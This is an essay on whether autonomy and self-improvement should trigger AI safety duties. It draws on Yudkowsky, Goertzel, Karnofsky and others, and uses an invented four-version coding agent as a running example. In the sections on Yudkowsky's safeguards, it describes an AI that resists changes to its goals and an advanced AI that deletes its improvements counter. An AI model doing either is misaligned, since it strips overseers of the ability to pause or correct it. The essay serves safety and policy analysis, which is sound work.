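# When should an AI system's capacity to act autonomously trigger safety requirements?

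## What a safety trigger is, and what autonomy and self-improvement mean

Governments and AI companies increasingly attach safety duties to some AI systems but not others. A duty might be to guard the system against theft, restrict who may use it, or stop developing it until better safeguards exist. These duties need a trigger, which is a fact about an AI system that brings a duty into force. Candidates include the computing power used to train the system, the tasks it can perform, the estimated probability that it will cause harm, and where it is used. One proposal is to use autonomy together with self-improvement as the trigger, so that strict requirements begin, roughly, when a system can act in the world without supervision and can increase its own intelligence. Both terms have several meanings, and the proposal changes considerably depending on which ones its supporters intend.

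### The parts of a trigger and the ways it can fail

A trigger consists of a property that counts, a test that detects it, and a duty that follows. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives an example in which the property is an AI model's ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success (Karnofsky suggests more than 10%). The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer's duty is to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent users from getting this advice, and to store it so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer who can't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

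Testing for the ability is difficult. Ideally, evaluators would give the model to some novices, withhold it from others, and see who managed to build a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so they use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, more cheaply, written questions about biology and chemistry. In practice, the duty therefore depends on a substitute test, which can be wrong in either direction. A model may fail because the evaluators prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or it may pass because it memorised similar problems during training. As a partial remedy, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the ability is near, before the model clearly has it.

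Even a perfect test would not help if the rule named the wrong property. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) uses terms from legal scholarship and calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A rule for every machine that can physically manipulate its surroundings would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. A rule for machines that achieve their goals would leave out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, which is dangerous because it fails at its task.

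So a trigger can burden harmless systems or miss dangerous ones, and either error can come from the chosen property or from the test for it. Karnofsky's buffer reduces the misses but causes more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, which people who disagree about the size of AI risks will judge differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

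Someone other than the developer may also need to check the result. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts whether they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it. They also generally agreed that AI companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

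### Models, scaffolds and agents

An AI model is a program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs into outputs. A model is only one part of the system people use. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, the scaffold sends the model a task, and the model's output names a tool, such as a command that runs a program. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record of the work, and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit. An agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it carry out a task over many steps.

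This makes it harder to decide what a trigger should test. The same model can fail a task with a poor scaffold and complete it with a better one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cautions that evaluation results may depend substantially on how testers configure the system, and recommends that they document the configuration. A developer who tests only the bare model could truthfully report that it lacks an ability, and a customer could later add a scaffold that supplies it.

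There is no settled definition of an agent. The Singapore Consensus includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, whereas *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A coding assistant that waits for approval before every edit is clearly an agent under Anthropic's definition, but it is doubtful whether it is one under the Singapore Consensus. Anthropic's definition is more useful for thinking about triggers because it leaves open how much supervision the agent has.

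### One system in four versions

Suppose a company builds a system that finds and repairs faults in software. It sells four versions, all using the same model.

| Version | What it does | Who approves a repair | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Suggests repairs | A person, who then makes the repair | Nothing |
| B | Makes repairs | A person, before each one | The software under repair |
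| C | Makes repairs unattended | Nobody | The software under repair, and cloud servers |
| D | Does what C does, and runs experiments to train its successor | Nobody | Everything C can change, and the training experiments |

The example is invented, but versions A to C are close to ordinary products. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user to approve each action, much like version B. The user can switch to automatic approval, which makes it more like version C, though it won't necessarily have access to cloud servers.

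### Autonomy as ability, permission or reach

Autonomy here means acting towards a goal without a person directing or approving each step. Calling a system autonomous may still refer to its ability to work unaided, its permission to do so, or what its tools let it do.

Ability is whether the system would succeed without human help. Version A never changes code, but it uses the same model that repairs software unattended in version C. It would gain C's ability as soon as the company gave it C's scaffold. Whoever writes a trigger based on ability therefore has to decide whether it covers only what a product can do as sold, or also what its model could do with tools that are easy to add.

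B differs from an otherwise identical system that nobody supervises only in permission. The company can withdraw permission by changing a setting, without retraining the system. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, uses "autonomy" mainly in this sense. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) ties autonomy to an agent's instructions and to the level of human involvement, which can range from approving every step to auditing afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as something developers can choose separately from capability.

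An agent's reach depends on its tools. IMDA has a separate term for reach, "action-space", and distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment that can't affect other systems) from agents that can use an organisation's internal systems or outside services. Reach also depends on whether an agent can change data or only read it. Version C would be just as unsupervised inside a sandbox, but a mistake there would do much less damage than one made with access to a company's cloud servers.

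Anthropic's records of Claude Code provide some evidence that ability and permission differ in practice. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that much of it came from users and the product. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". This seems right, although minutes of uninterrupted work are a poor measure of ability, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and the mix of users and tasks was changing throughout.

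The vocabulary makes it easy to mix these senses up. IMDA gives "capabilities" as another name for action-space, which is a matter of tools and permissions. Schuett lists automated decision-making among the capabilities that a law could name, with a definition from European data protection guidance: the ability to make decisions "by technological means without human involvement". Version C plainly meets that definition. Version A doesn't, since a person makes the final decision, and yet the two share a model. A legislator could thus write a rule about capability and end up with one that a company escapes by adding an approval button. (That might be a perfectly good rule, but it is a different one.)

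### What counts as self-improvement

Self-improvement means that an AI system raises its own abilities or those of its successors. The most literal form is a program that rewrites its own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks parents from the archive, each parent edits a copy of its own code to make a new agent, and a coding benchmark scores the result. The underlying model stays fixed, so only the scaffold changes. The developers reason that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. That is plausible, but a higher benchmark score is only indirect evidence that an agent has become better at improving itself.

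This kind of self-improvement already exists in a system similar to the invented example. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), fixes reported software bugs and changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works. Version B could do the same with a person approving every edit, and would then be improving itself with almost no autonomy in the permission sense.

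An AI system can also contribute to research on its successor without changing its own code. It might write training software, prepare data or, like version D, run experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for this broader process, in which AI advances AI research and the resulting systems advance it further. The "self" is then the whole development effort, including the people involved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 discussion of machines that could help design more capable machines, and stresses that it doesn't require one program to rewrite itself.

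In the most demanding sense, self-improvement means running the whole cycle without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for something close to this, where AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction. The systems may still depend on human-built data centres and electricity. Version D, as described, meets the most demanding sense only if the system also chooses the experiments, judges the results and puts the successor into service, with nobody checking. There is a range of cases between D and that point, and even extensive help with research is not evidence that a system can sustain the whole process.

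"Recursive" adds a separate condition, that the improvements build on one another. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose classification appears in *ReSI* (2026), distinguishes a system that modifies itself, a system that improves within a fixed algorithm, and a recursively improving one, where each version is better at optimising the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research operation, in which better AI raises research productivity and, after a delay, leads to better AI. The loop can be highly closed while people still do a substantial part of the work, provided that they check and use the AI's contributions efficiently. A loop without people may also fail to produce improvement. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), models that train on their own outputs improve where answers are checkable, as in mathematics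 and code, and get worse where they aren't.

These differences matter when drafting a legal definition. Schuett offers a possible one for recursive self-improvement: "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Live-SWE-Agent would seem to meet it, and so arguably would a chatbot that revises its draft answers. Version D might not, if its successor is a separate model, because D's own performance would not change. Read literally, the definition is both too broad and too narrow. Schuett proposed recursive self-improvement as easier to define than general intelligence, which it probably is.

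### The candidate triggers

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds based on estimated risk, on capability and on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. With the setting added, and the risk and capability versions narrowed to the concerns about autonomy and runaway growth, there are four candidates:

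- The duty begins when there is even a small estimated chance that a system will set off runaway growth in intelligence.
- The duty begins when a system has the ability to act in the world without supervision and to increase its own intelligence.
- The duty begins when a system is built in a certain way, as judged by its code, its training method or its training compute (the EU's AI Act, for instance, places added requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations).
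- The duty begins when someone uses a system in a certain setting or gives it certain permissions, such as the unattended access to cloud servers that version C has and version B lacks.

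## The view that a small chance of runaway growth is enough

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rapid climb from roughly human to far greater intelligence through self-improvement. If one went wrong, it might kill everyone, so some people think even a small chance of one should trigger safety requirements. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky, then at the nonprofit Singularity Institute, said developers should have certain safeguards ready by the time a hard takeoff is "even remotely possible". "Friendly" here means that an AI's goals are good for people. Most of the safeguards are features of the AI's own goals and reasoning rather than restrictions on who may use it.

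### Eurisko and the atmosphere

Yudkowsky's main example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted of heuristics (rules of thumb) that could modify one another, and Lenat left it running overnight and checked the results in the morning. Eurisko designed a fleet that won a tournament of the war game Traveller TCS, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. One of its heuristics entered its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, so the program used it more often.

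According to Yudkowsky, Lenat took a real but tiny risk by switching Eurisko on, though the idea seems absurd now. Nobody had run a system of that kind before, and nobody yet knew that this style of AI was a dead end. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. If one had begun, nothing in the design would have guided it. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had thought about the risk.

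By 1942 Robert Oppenheimer had considered whether the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. Several Manhattan Project physicists did the calculations, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out in a 1946 report. The calculations showed that however hot a section of the atmosphere became, it would lose energy through radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. For Yudkowsky, the lesson is that the physicists checked, because a risk to the whole planet is always worth taking seriously.

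Yudkowsky writes that people allegedly put the chance of ignition at three in a million before the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces that number to a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck. Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the chance had been above roughly three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes the number as a condition for going ahead. If Buck's account is right, three in a million was Compton's threshold for stopping work, and only loosely an estimate of the risk.

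Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later denied that there had ever been such a probability, because ignition was impossible. I don't think this conflicts with his earlier statement that the public's concern was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination (Bethe, 1946).

 Something can be physically impossible and still have a non-zero probability for a person who hasn't yet done the calculation.

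### Why the safeguards have to come early

The Eurisko example shows that a developer could be unprepared, and Yudkowsky also argues that danger may arrive before developers are ready. In his view, the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends only on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own source code. Safety work doesn't change that point, but cheaper computing does, because a system with more computing power could take off at a lower level of intelligence. Since Yudkowsky expects a hostile AI of greater than human intelligence to mean total loss for humanity, any safety work has to be done beforehand.

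The part about rewriting source code is outdated. It suits a program like Eurisko, whose abilities lay in its code, but the abilities of today's systems lie mostly in a trained model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its scaffold while the model stays fixed, and improving the model would require new training runs, which take time and computing power. But the argument for starting early doesn't depend on the exact formula. It only requires that the takeoff point be independent of how much safety work has been done, which still seems right.

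Yudkowsky asks more of some developers than others. The Singularity Institute, which was deliberately trying to build a self-improving AI, should add safeguards two or more steps before they become necessary. A company that sees a serious chance of its AI eventually exceeding human intelligence should build the structural features one step ahead. For the content of the AI's values, it can do just the 10% of the work that gives 90% of the benefit. The safeguards a company needs depend on its AI's ability to improve itself, its present and expected intelligence, and its computing power. Yudkowsky thought that no commercial system of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, and accepted that a company wouldn't want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. The main aim was to build systems that could take stronger safeguards later.

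Most of the book's detailed conditions are abilities:

| When the AI can... | It needs... |
| --- | --- |
| Resist changes to its highest goals, or work out that it should protect them | To treat those goals as possibly wrong, and its programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones |
| Make decisions that turn on why those statements count as evidence | At least a basic model of what shapes the programmers' moral views |
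| Understand its own architecture | To recognise that the design of its goal system could be wrong, as well as the goals |
| Show any real general intelligence | All of these features in full, with tests of the last one |

No row includes a probability. An evaluator could test whether a system resists changes to its goals, and wouldn't need a view on how likely a hard takeoff is. Yudkowsky therefore uses abilities to trigger particular safeguards, and the remote chance of a takeoff to set a deadline for being minimally prepared. Staying "one step ahead" still requires some forecasting, since a developer has to guess which ability comes next. Karnofsky's buffer has the same difficulty.

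### Controlled ascent

If the developers fall behind anyway and the AI could take off before its safeguards are ready, Yudkowsky proposes a "controlled ascent", in which the AI holds off on further self-improvement while the programmers catch up. In a primitive system, an "improvements counter" can start the pause.

A program like Eurisko might make about 1,000 improvements on an average day, such as new heuristics or better settings. A counter goes up with each improvement, and the program checks the total every time because a lot could happen in an hour. In the simplest version, if the program makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, it alerts the programmers, saves itself and shuts down.

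Yudkowsky also describes a gentler version that counts only improvements that no programmer has validated. The programmers might get a warning at 10,000. At 50,000 the program stops trying to improve itself but keeps running, and at 51,000 it shuts down. Programmers who validate the day's changes every evening would never reach the limit. If they notice a burst of 10,000 improvements an hour and see nothing wrong, they can keep validating and let the burst continue.

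The counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, or one that finished within the first 50,000. A more advanced AI might also delete the counter, perhaps taking it for a bug. Yudkowsky says that once an AI is that advanced, the pause works only if the AI's own goals support it, for instance because the AI accepts that too much unguided change could corrupt those goals. He calls the counter a makeshift but recommends it for every recursively self-improving system, however primitive. A counter would be fairly easy to add to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose archive could supply the count. It is less obvious what to count when a system trains a new model, because a single training run changes a huge number of parameters.

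### When a small chance justifies the cost

Let *p* be the chance that a system causes the disaster, *r* the share of that risk that a safeguard removes, and *L* the loss if the disaster happens. The safeguard is worth its cost, *C*, when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

With Compton's probability of three in a million and a world population of eight billion, *p* × *L* is 0.000003 × 8,000,000,000, or 24,000 expected deaths. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would reduce expected deaths by 2,400. The expected loss is large even though most people would round the probability to zero, and this estimate excludes everyone who might have been born later.

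Whether this is enough depends on the duty. To compare lives with money, suppose a society will pay $10 million to prevent one death, which makes *L* $80 quadrillion. The $10 million figure and the costs below are invented.

| Safeguard | Cost | Smallest *p* × *r* that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An improvements counter | $5,000 of a programmer's time | About 6 in 100 trillion |
| Better protection against theft of the model | $100 million | 1 in 800 million |
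| A year's delay to a technology that would save a million lives a year | 1 million lives | 1 in 8,000 |

At a probability of three in a million, the counter is clearly worthwhile, and so is the better protection, even if it removes only a thousandth of the risk. The delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes all of the risk, because it would lose a million lives to save an expected 24,000. So a small chance of runaway growth can justify some duties but falls far short of justifying others. Yudkowsky's recommendations roughly follow this pattern. He recommends the counter, which takes little effort, for every self-improving system, and the most demanding standard for projects that intend to go beyond human intelligence.

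### Nobody can calculate the chance

The physicists could settle their question because they had a theory of how fast the reactions would release energy and how fast the air would lose it. The 1946 report still ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Nobody has a comparable theory of how much computing power and programming skill would start a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky compares the threshold to the critical mass of a bomb, but has no way of calculating it. *r* is hardly better known than *p*. Yudkowsky concedes that, for an AI without general intelligence, nobody can guarantee that any safeguard would survive a takeoff.

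The physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed that AI companies do the calculation anyway. The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* explains that the result, which they call the "Compton constant", is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives Tegmark's own figure as 90%. (Both articles put Compton's limit at one in three million, a ninth of the number Buck reported.) But a figure for a hypothetical superintelligence is of little help in deciding whether a company's next coding agent needs stronger safeguards.

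The same goes for AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe in general. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports similar answers from people working in AI safety who were asked about human extinction within a decade. At 10%, the expected loss is 800 million lives, so the case for AI safety work as a whole doesn't rest on a tiny probability. But these estimates cover the whole field over many years, while a trigger has to pick out particular systems. Someone could believe the 10% and think that nearly all of it comes from systems nobody has built yet.

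A standard of "remotely possible" seems to exclude almost nothing. Eurisko met it mainly because it was new, and almost any program with a new design would meet it for the same reason. The source code turned up in Stanford's archives in 2023, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, and anyone can now download it from seveno4's *EURISKO* repository and run it. Hardly anyone would call that an existential risk. The program is no safer than when Lenat first ran it, but people have learned more about what such programs can do. A probability trigger therefore depends on the assessor's knowledge as well as on the system, and a company and a regulator could look at identical code and honestly disagree about whether the duty applies.

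### Goertzel's objection

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had worked with the institute, disputed its claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. In a 2002 essay, Goertzel had favoured a trigger based on autonomy and growing intelligence. Goertzel accepts that a hard takeoff is possible, but knows of no way to estimate the odds with much confidence, and objects that showing it is possible is very different from showing it is likely. Goertzel also thinks a takeoff is very unlikely before some system has obviously reached the general intelligence of a very bright human, and expects fairly gradual progress to that level. Goertzel therefore argues that developers should build early systems, study how they behave, and use what they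 learn to decide what to do next. Goertzel adds that delay would do harm too, because people are dying of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure.

Most of this addresses a much stronger claim than the one at issue here. A small chance of disaster can justify a precaution even if the Scary Idea is false. But in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel describes people moving from the strong claim to the weak one. Goertzel recalls asking Anna Salamon, who was giving a guest lecture in 2010, why an AI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. Salamon answered that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly. When Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, Salamon argued only that the risk was not zero and that, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe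 than sorry. Goertzel reports similar exchanges with several others, including Yudkowsky, and considers it dishonest to assert the strong claim confidently but defend only the weak one. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to Muehlhauser's satisfaction.

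Goertzel is right to complain about the switch to a weaker claim, but his complaint doesn't make that claim false. A nonzero risk is a good reason to install an improvements counter, but not to stop a research programme that might save many lives. Anyone who wants the more demanding duty has to argue that *p* is large enough to justify it.

A defender of early safeguards can answer that ignorance of *p* is no evidence that *p* is low. If nobody can estimate the odds of a takeoff, nobody has shown that it is safe to go without safeguards. This is correct, but Goertzel doesn't rely on ignorance alone, since "very unlikely before human-level intelligence" is itself an estimate. Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about that estimate. Yudkowsky thinks that enough computing power could allow a takeoff from a lower level, in which case the early systems Goertzel wants to study could themselves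 be dangerous. Neither had a tested theory to settle the question. Still, the reply from ignorance doesn't show that *p* is high, and it gives no way to rank one system above another. It supports adopting safeguards that impose little burden for now and trying to learn more, preferably by methods that don't require switching on the system in question.

### Vast losses and tiny chances

Another problem with the calculation is that a large enough *L* can make up for almost any *p*. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky very loosely estimates that humanity's future in the reachable galaxies could contain 10^80 centuries of life. If *L* is that large, a safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster by one part in 10^60 is still worth 10^20 centuries of life, which is more than enough to justify banning all computers.

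Yudkowsky had already described a more extreme form of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save an unimaginable number of people. However unlikely the story is, the stranger can name a number big enough to make paying look worthwhile. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution then, and in 2013 he still considered the proposed one tentative. *Pascal's Muggle* argues that the formal difficulty, in which expected values never settle on a finite total, arises only with numbers far beyond 10^80, which are too large for the ordinary universe.

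That may be true, but in practice nobody can tell whether a rule lowers the chance of extinction by one part in 10^60 or raises it by the same amount. Goertzel suspects that advanced AI is humanity's best hope of surviving the century, and if there is even a tiny chance that this is right, the expected harm from delay is also enormous. The two effects won't cancel exactly, so whether the rule does more good than harm depends on a difference nobody can estimate.

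Dismissing every argument about high stakes for this reason would be a mistake. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) criticises people who conclude that a probability must be tiny because the argument would work even if it were. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 is an ordinary small risk, which weakens the case for action without making it absurd. It suggests that the worry might reasonably begin at a probability of 10^-10, but leaves the boundary open. Three in a million is 30,000 times larger than that.

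A usable rule would need a probability threshold below which the duty doesn't apply. Compton's condition included such a threshold, which "even remotely possible" lacks. Yudkowsky seems to have moved toward this view by 2013, writing that there is no reason to worry about tiny chances of a large impact when medium-sized chances are available.

### How the view sorts the four versions

Read literally, "even remotely possible" probably covers all four versions of the software-repair system. Version D, which helps to train its successor, is the most obvious case, but the others share its model, and a customer could give any of them a new scaffold. The chance that this leads to runaway growth is presumably tiny but not zero.

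The cost calculation separates them better. A precaution costing a few thousand dollars might be justified for all four, while an expensive one would be justified only by a much higher *p*, which D is most likely to have. But the company would have to estimate the probabilities, and it has no reliable way to do so.

Under Yudkowsky's ability triggers, if the shared model can work out that it should protect its goals from change, all four versions need the matching safeguard, including A, which can't change anything. The improvements counter applies to D, and to B or C only if the software being repaired is their own. If the counter tracks unvalidated changes, D could keep improving its successor as long as people kept up with the review, but would have to stop when they fell too far behind. That limit doesn't require an estimate of *p*. It depends on how much self-improvement has happened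 without supervision, so it is already close to a trigger based on both autonomy and self-improvement.

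## The view that acting autonomously and growing more intelligent should be the trigger

An improvements counter pauses a program that has changed itself too much since anyone last checked it. The same thought supports a broader rule, in which strict requirements apply to any system that both acts without supervision and raises its own intelligence. The case for this paired trigger runs as follows:

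1. While people operate a system, someone can check what it does and answer for the results.
2. Autonomy removes that check.
3. Self-improvement makes earlier safety tests out of date.
4. A system with both properties can therefore do harm that nobody supervised and no test predicted, so strict duties should begin there.

### Goertzel's essay

Most of this view appears in Goertzel's essay *Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002). Goertzel wrote that the AI programs then in use were too primitive for their morality to be a serious issue. They could be intelligent in narrow domains, but they lacked autonomy. People operated them, and their output affected the world only through what people did with it. If someone used such a program for something immoral, a human was to blame for setting it up that way. Goertzel expected this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal and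 probably surpass human intelligence. He thought the possibility of a hard takeoff made the matter more urgent, partly because an AGI that rewrote its own code might remove any moral rules its programmers had included.

Goertzel favoured autonomy and growing intelligence as a joint trigger only in a loose sense. His essay doesn't specify any duties or when they should begin. For him, the moral issue arises once a system is autonomous and generally intelligent, whether or not it improves itself, and self-modification only makes it more urgent. Yudkowsky's first reply, *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), posted to the futurist email list SL4, discusses the essay's theory of values and doesn't mention autonomy.

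Goertzel and Pitt (2012) come closer to this view in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, where they recommend that the early stages of recursive self-improvement happen "relatively slowly and with rich human involvement". In other words, developers should keep a system from acting autonomously while it is learning to improve itself. But this is advice to developers, and in the same paper Goertzel and Pitt are pessimistic about governments regulating AGI at all.

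### What autonomy takes away

Goertzel's essay is mostly about who is responsible for a system, which is a separate question from whether anyone checks its actions. If version C deleted a customer's database, the company that sold it would be as much to blame as if version B had done so, but with B a person would have had a chance to notice the mistake first. So the argument is strongest if autonomy removes the human check without changing who is to blame.

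Human approval is sometimes a weak check even before it is removed. Suppose B proposes 400 repairs a day. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each will finish in a little over an hour and catch only the obvious blunders. Spending five minutes on each would take 33 hours, more than four people working full-time could do in a day. The premise about people operating a system applies only to people who have the time and knowledge to judge what it does, and an approval button doesn't guarantee either.

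Proponents of this view must also specify whether the trigger is a system's ability to act autonomously or its permission to do so. Permission removes the human check, but people are tempted to grant it once a system is capable. Users have to watch a system that often fails without help. Once it usually succeeds, watching it takes a lot of effort and catches few mistakes, so people tend to stop, as many users of Claude Code did with experience. A trigger based on ability would therefore impose safety requirements before the check disappears, but it would also cover systems that people still supervise carefully.

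### Why self-improvement makes tests out of date

A safety test is evidence about the version that evaluators tested. Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, describes in *Novamente goal system* (2002) how later versions might lose an earlier version's friendliness to people. Suppose an AI tries to stay friendly while it modifies itself, but makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is friendly. It will aim at this less accurate idea of friendliness in the next round, and further errors can build on the first even if no single round goes badly wrong. The idea can also drift without any error, because its meaning depends on its links to the AI's other concepts, which also change.

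A simple model shows how fast this could matter. If each round of self-modification has a probability *e* of breaking whatever the test measured, and nothing repairs it, the chance that the result still holds after *n* rounds is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1%, an invented figure, the chance is 90% after 10 rounds, 37% after 100, and below 1% after 500.

The model leaves out the possibility that the AI might get better at avoiding errors. As Goertzel understood Yudkowsky, an AI intelligent enough for sophisticated self-modification would make so few errors of inference that its idea of friendliness wouldn't drift. In the model, *e* would then fall as the system improved. If it started at 1% and halved every round, the result would still hold indefinitely with a probability of about 98%. So a lot depends on whether *e* falls quickly enough, and neither of them had any data on that. In a message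 quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: supergoal stability* (2002), Goertzel compares such reasoning to the rough arguments about the stability of weather systems that were popular before scientists took chaos seriously.

Self-modification might also remove faults. In an email that Atkins (2000) reposted in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Goertzel called adaptability the "saving grace" of digital intelligence, since AI systems with violent impulses could rewire themselves to be less violent. He may be right, but a favourable test would still be out of date once the system had modified itself, and nobody would know whether it had become more or less violent until someone tested it again.

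Test results may go out of date sooner for some values than for others. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel guesses that abstract values are the most likely to survive repeated self-modification. One example is the creation of new patterns, which a developer can define mathematically and build in as a goal. An AI has to learn what life and happiness are before it can value them, and Goertzel expects a narrower rule such as "be good to humans" to drift more easily still. If he is right, tests give the least lasting assurance about the values that protect people most directly. However, Yudkowsky disagreed with the underlying theory, and Goertzel admitted that nobody knew which values would survive.

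The obvious remedy is to test every new version before using it. Drexler points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that each release of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software, whatever process produced it. Self-improvement then defeats testing only when new versions go into use faster than people can test them, or without anyone deciding to use them. The best reason for pairing autonomy with growing intelligence is that supervising self-improvement largely means retesting after each change, and a system that improves itself autonomously skips that step.

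Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about much else, but they also gave people a continuing role. Goertzel thought it quite possible that Novamente would need constant contact with friendly humans to keep a humanly desirable idea of friendliness. Yudkowsky saw no great difficulty in keeping even very abstract goals stable if they were tied to concrete experience and remained subject to feedback, which could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

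### Whether either property is enough alone

The table sorts the four versions of the software-repair system by what they actually do.

| | A person approves each step | Nobody approves the steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doesn't improve itself or a successor** | A, and B in ordinary use | C |
| **Improves itself or a successor** | B, when it repairs its own scaffold | D |

Version C can do harm, since one bad repair on a cloud server could shut down a customer's business for a day. But its model will be the same next month, so the company's test results will still apply, and the company can learn something about every other copy from each accident. Audits and limits on access seem proportionate. When B repairs its own scaffold, a person has to approve every edit, and the main danger is that people approve edits they don't understand. The company therefore needs competent reviewers and regular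 retesting. D has neither a fixed model nor human approval of its edits, unless the company adds one of these safeguards. Autonomy or growing intelligence alone justifies some duties, and the combination arguably justifies the strictest.

Some harmless programs also have this combination. Eurisko, running overnight, belongs in the same cell as D, and so does a spam filter that retrains itself every night on messages its users have marked as junk.

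One way to exclude the spam filter is to define self-improvement more strictly. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, quotes three grades of self-modification that Goertzel explained by analogy with the brain. Human brains have the mildest grade, in which people learn better ways of learning but the low-level learning machinery stays fixed. A brain with the intermediate grade could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. A brain with the most radical grade could replace its neurons with entirely different structures. Yudkowsky classes the mildest grade as "weak" self-improvement and the other two as "strong". In weak self-improvement, a process keeps adding to a store of content without becoming more powerful itself, as happens with human culture.

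The spam filter's self-improvement is weak because its learning method never changes. Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools around a fixed model, is probably a weak case too. D is a strong case because its experiments can change how its successor learns. But Eurisko, which turned out to be harmless, also looks like a fairly strong case, because its heuristics could modify the heuristics that did the modifying.

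So the trigger also needs a minimum level of ability. Goertzel's essay has one, since it is about systems with general intelligence. How high the minimum should be depends on how fast improvement would go. *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes a 2003 message in which Goertzel says the key division is between people who think a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expect a gradual approach to true AI. If the second group is right, the minimum could safely be near human level. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky says he hoped to persuade Goertzel that rapid growth was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign" for it. That seems a sensible compromise when the extra margin adds little burden, but it doesn't settle where a burdensome duty should begin.

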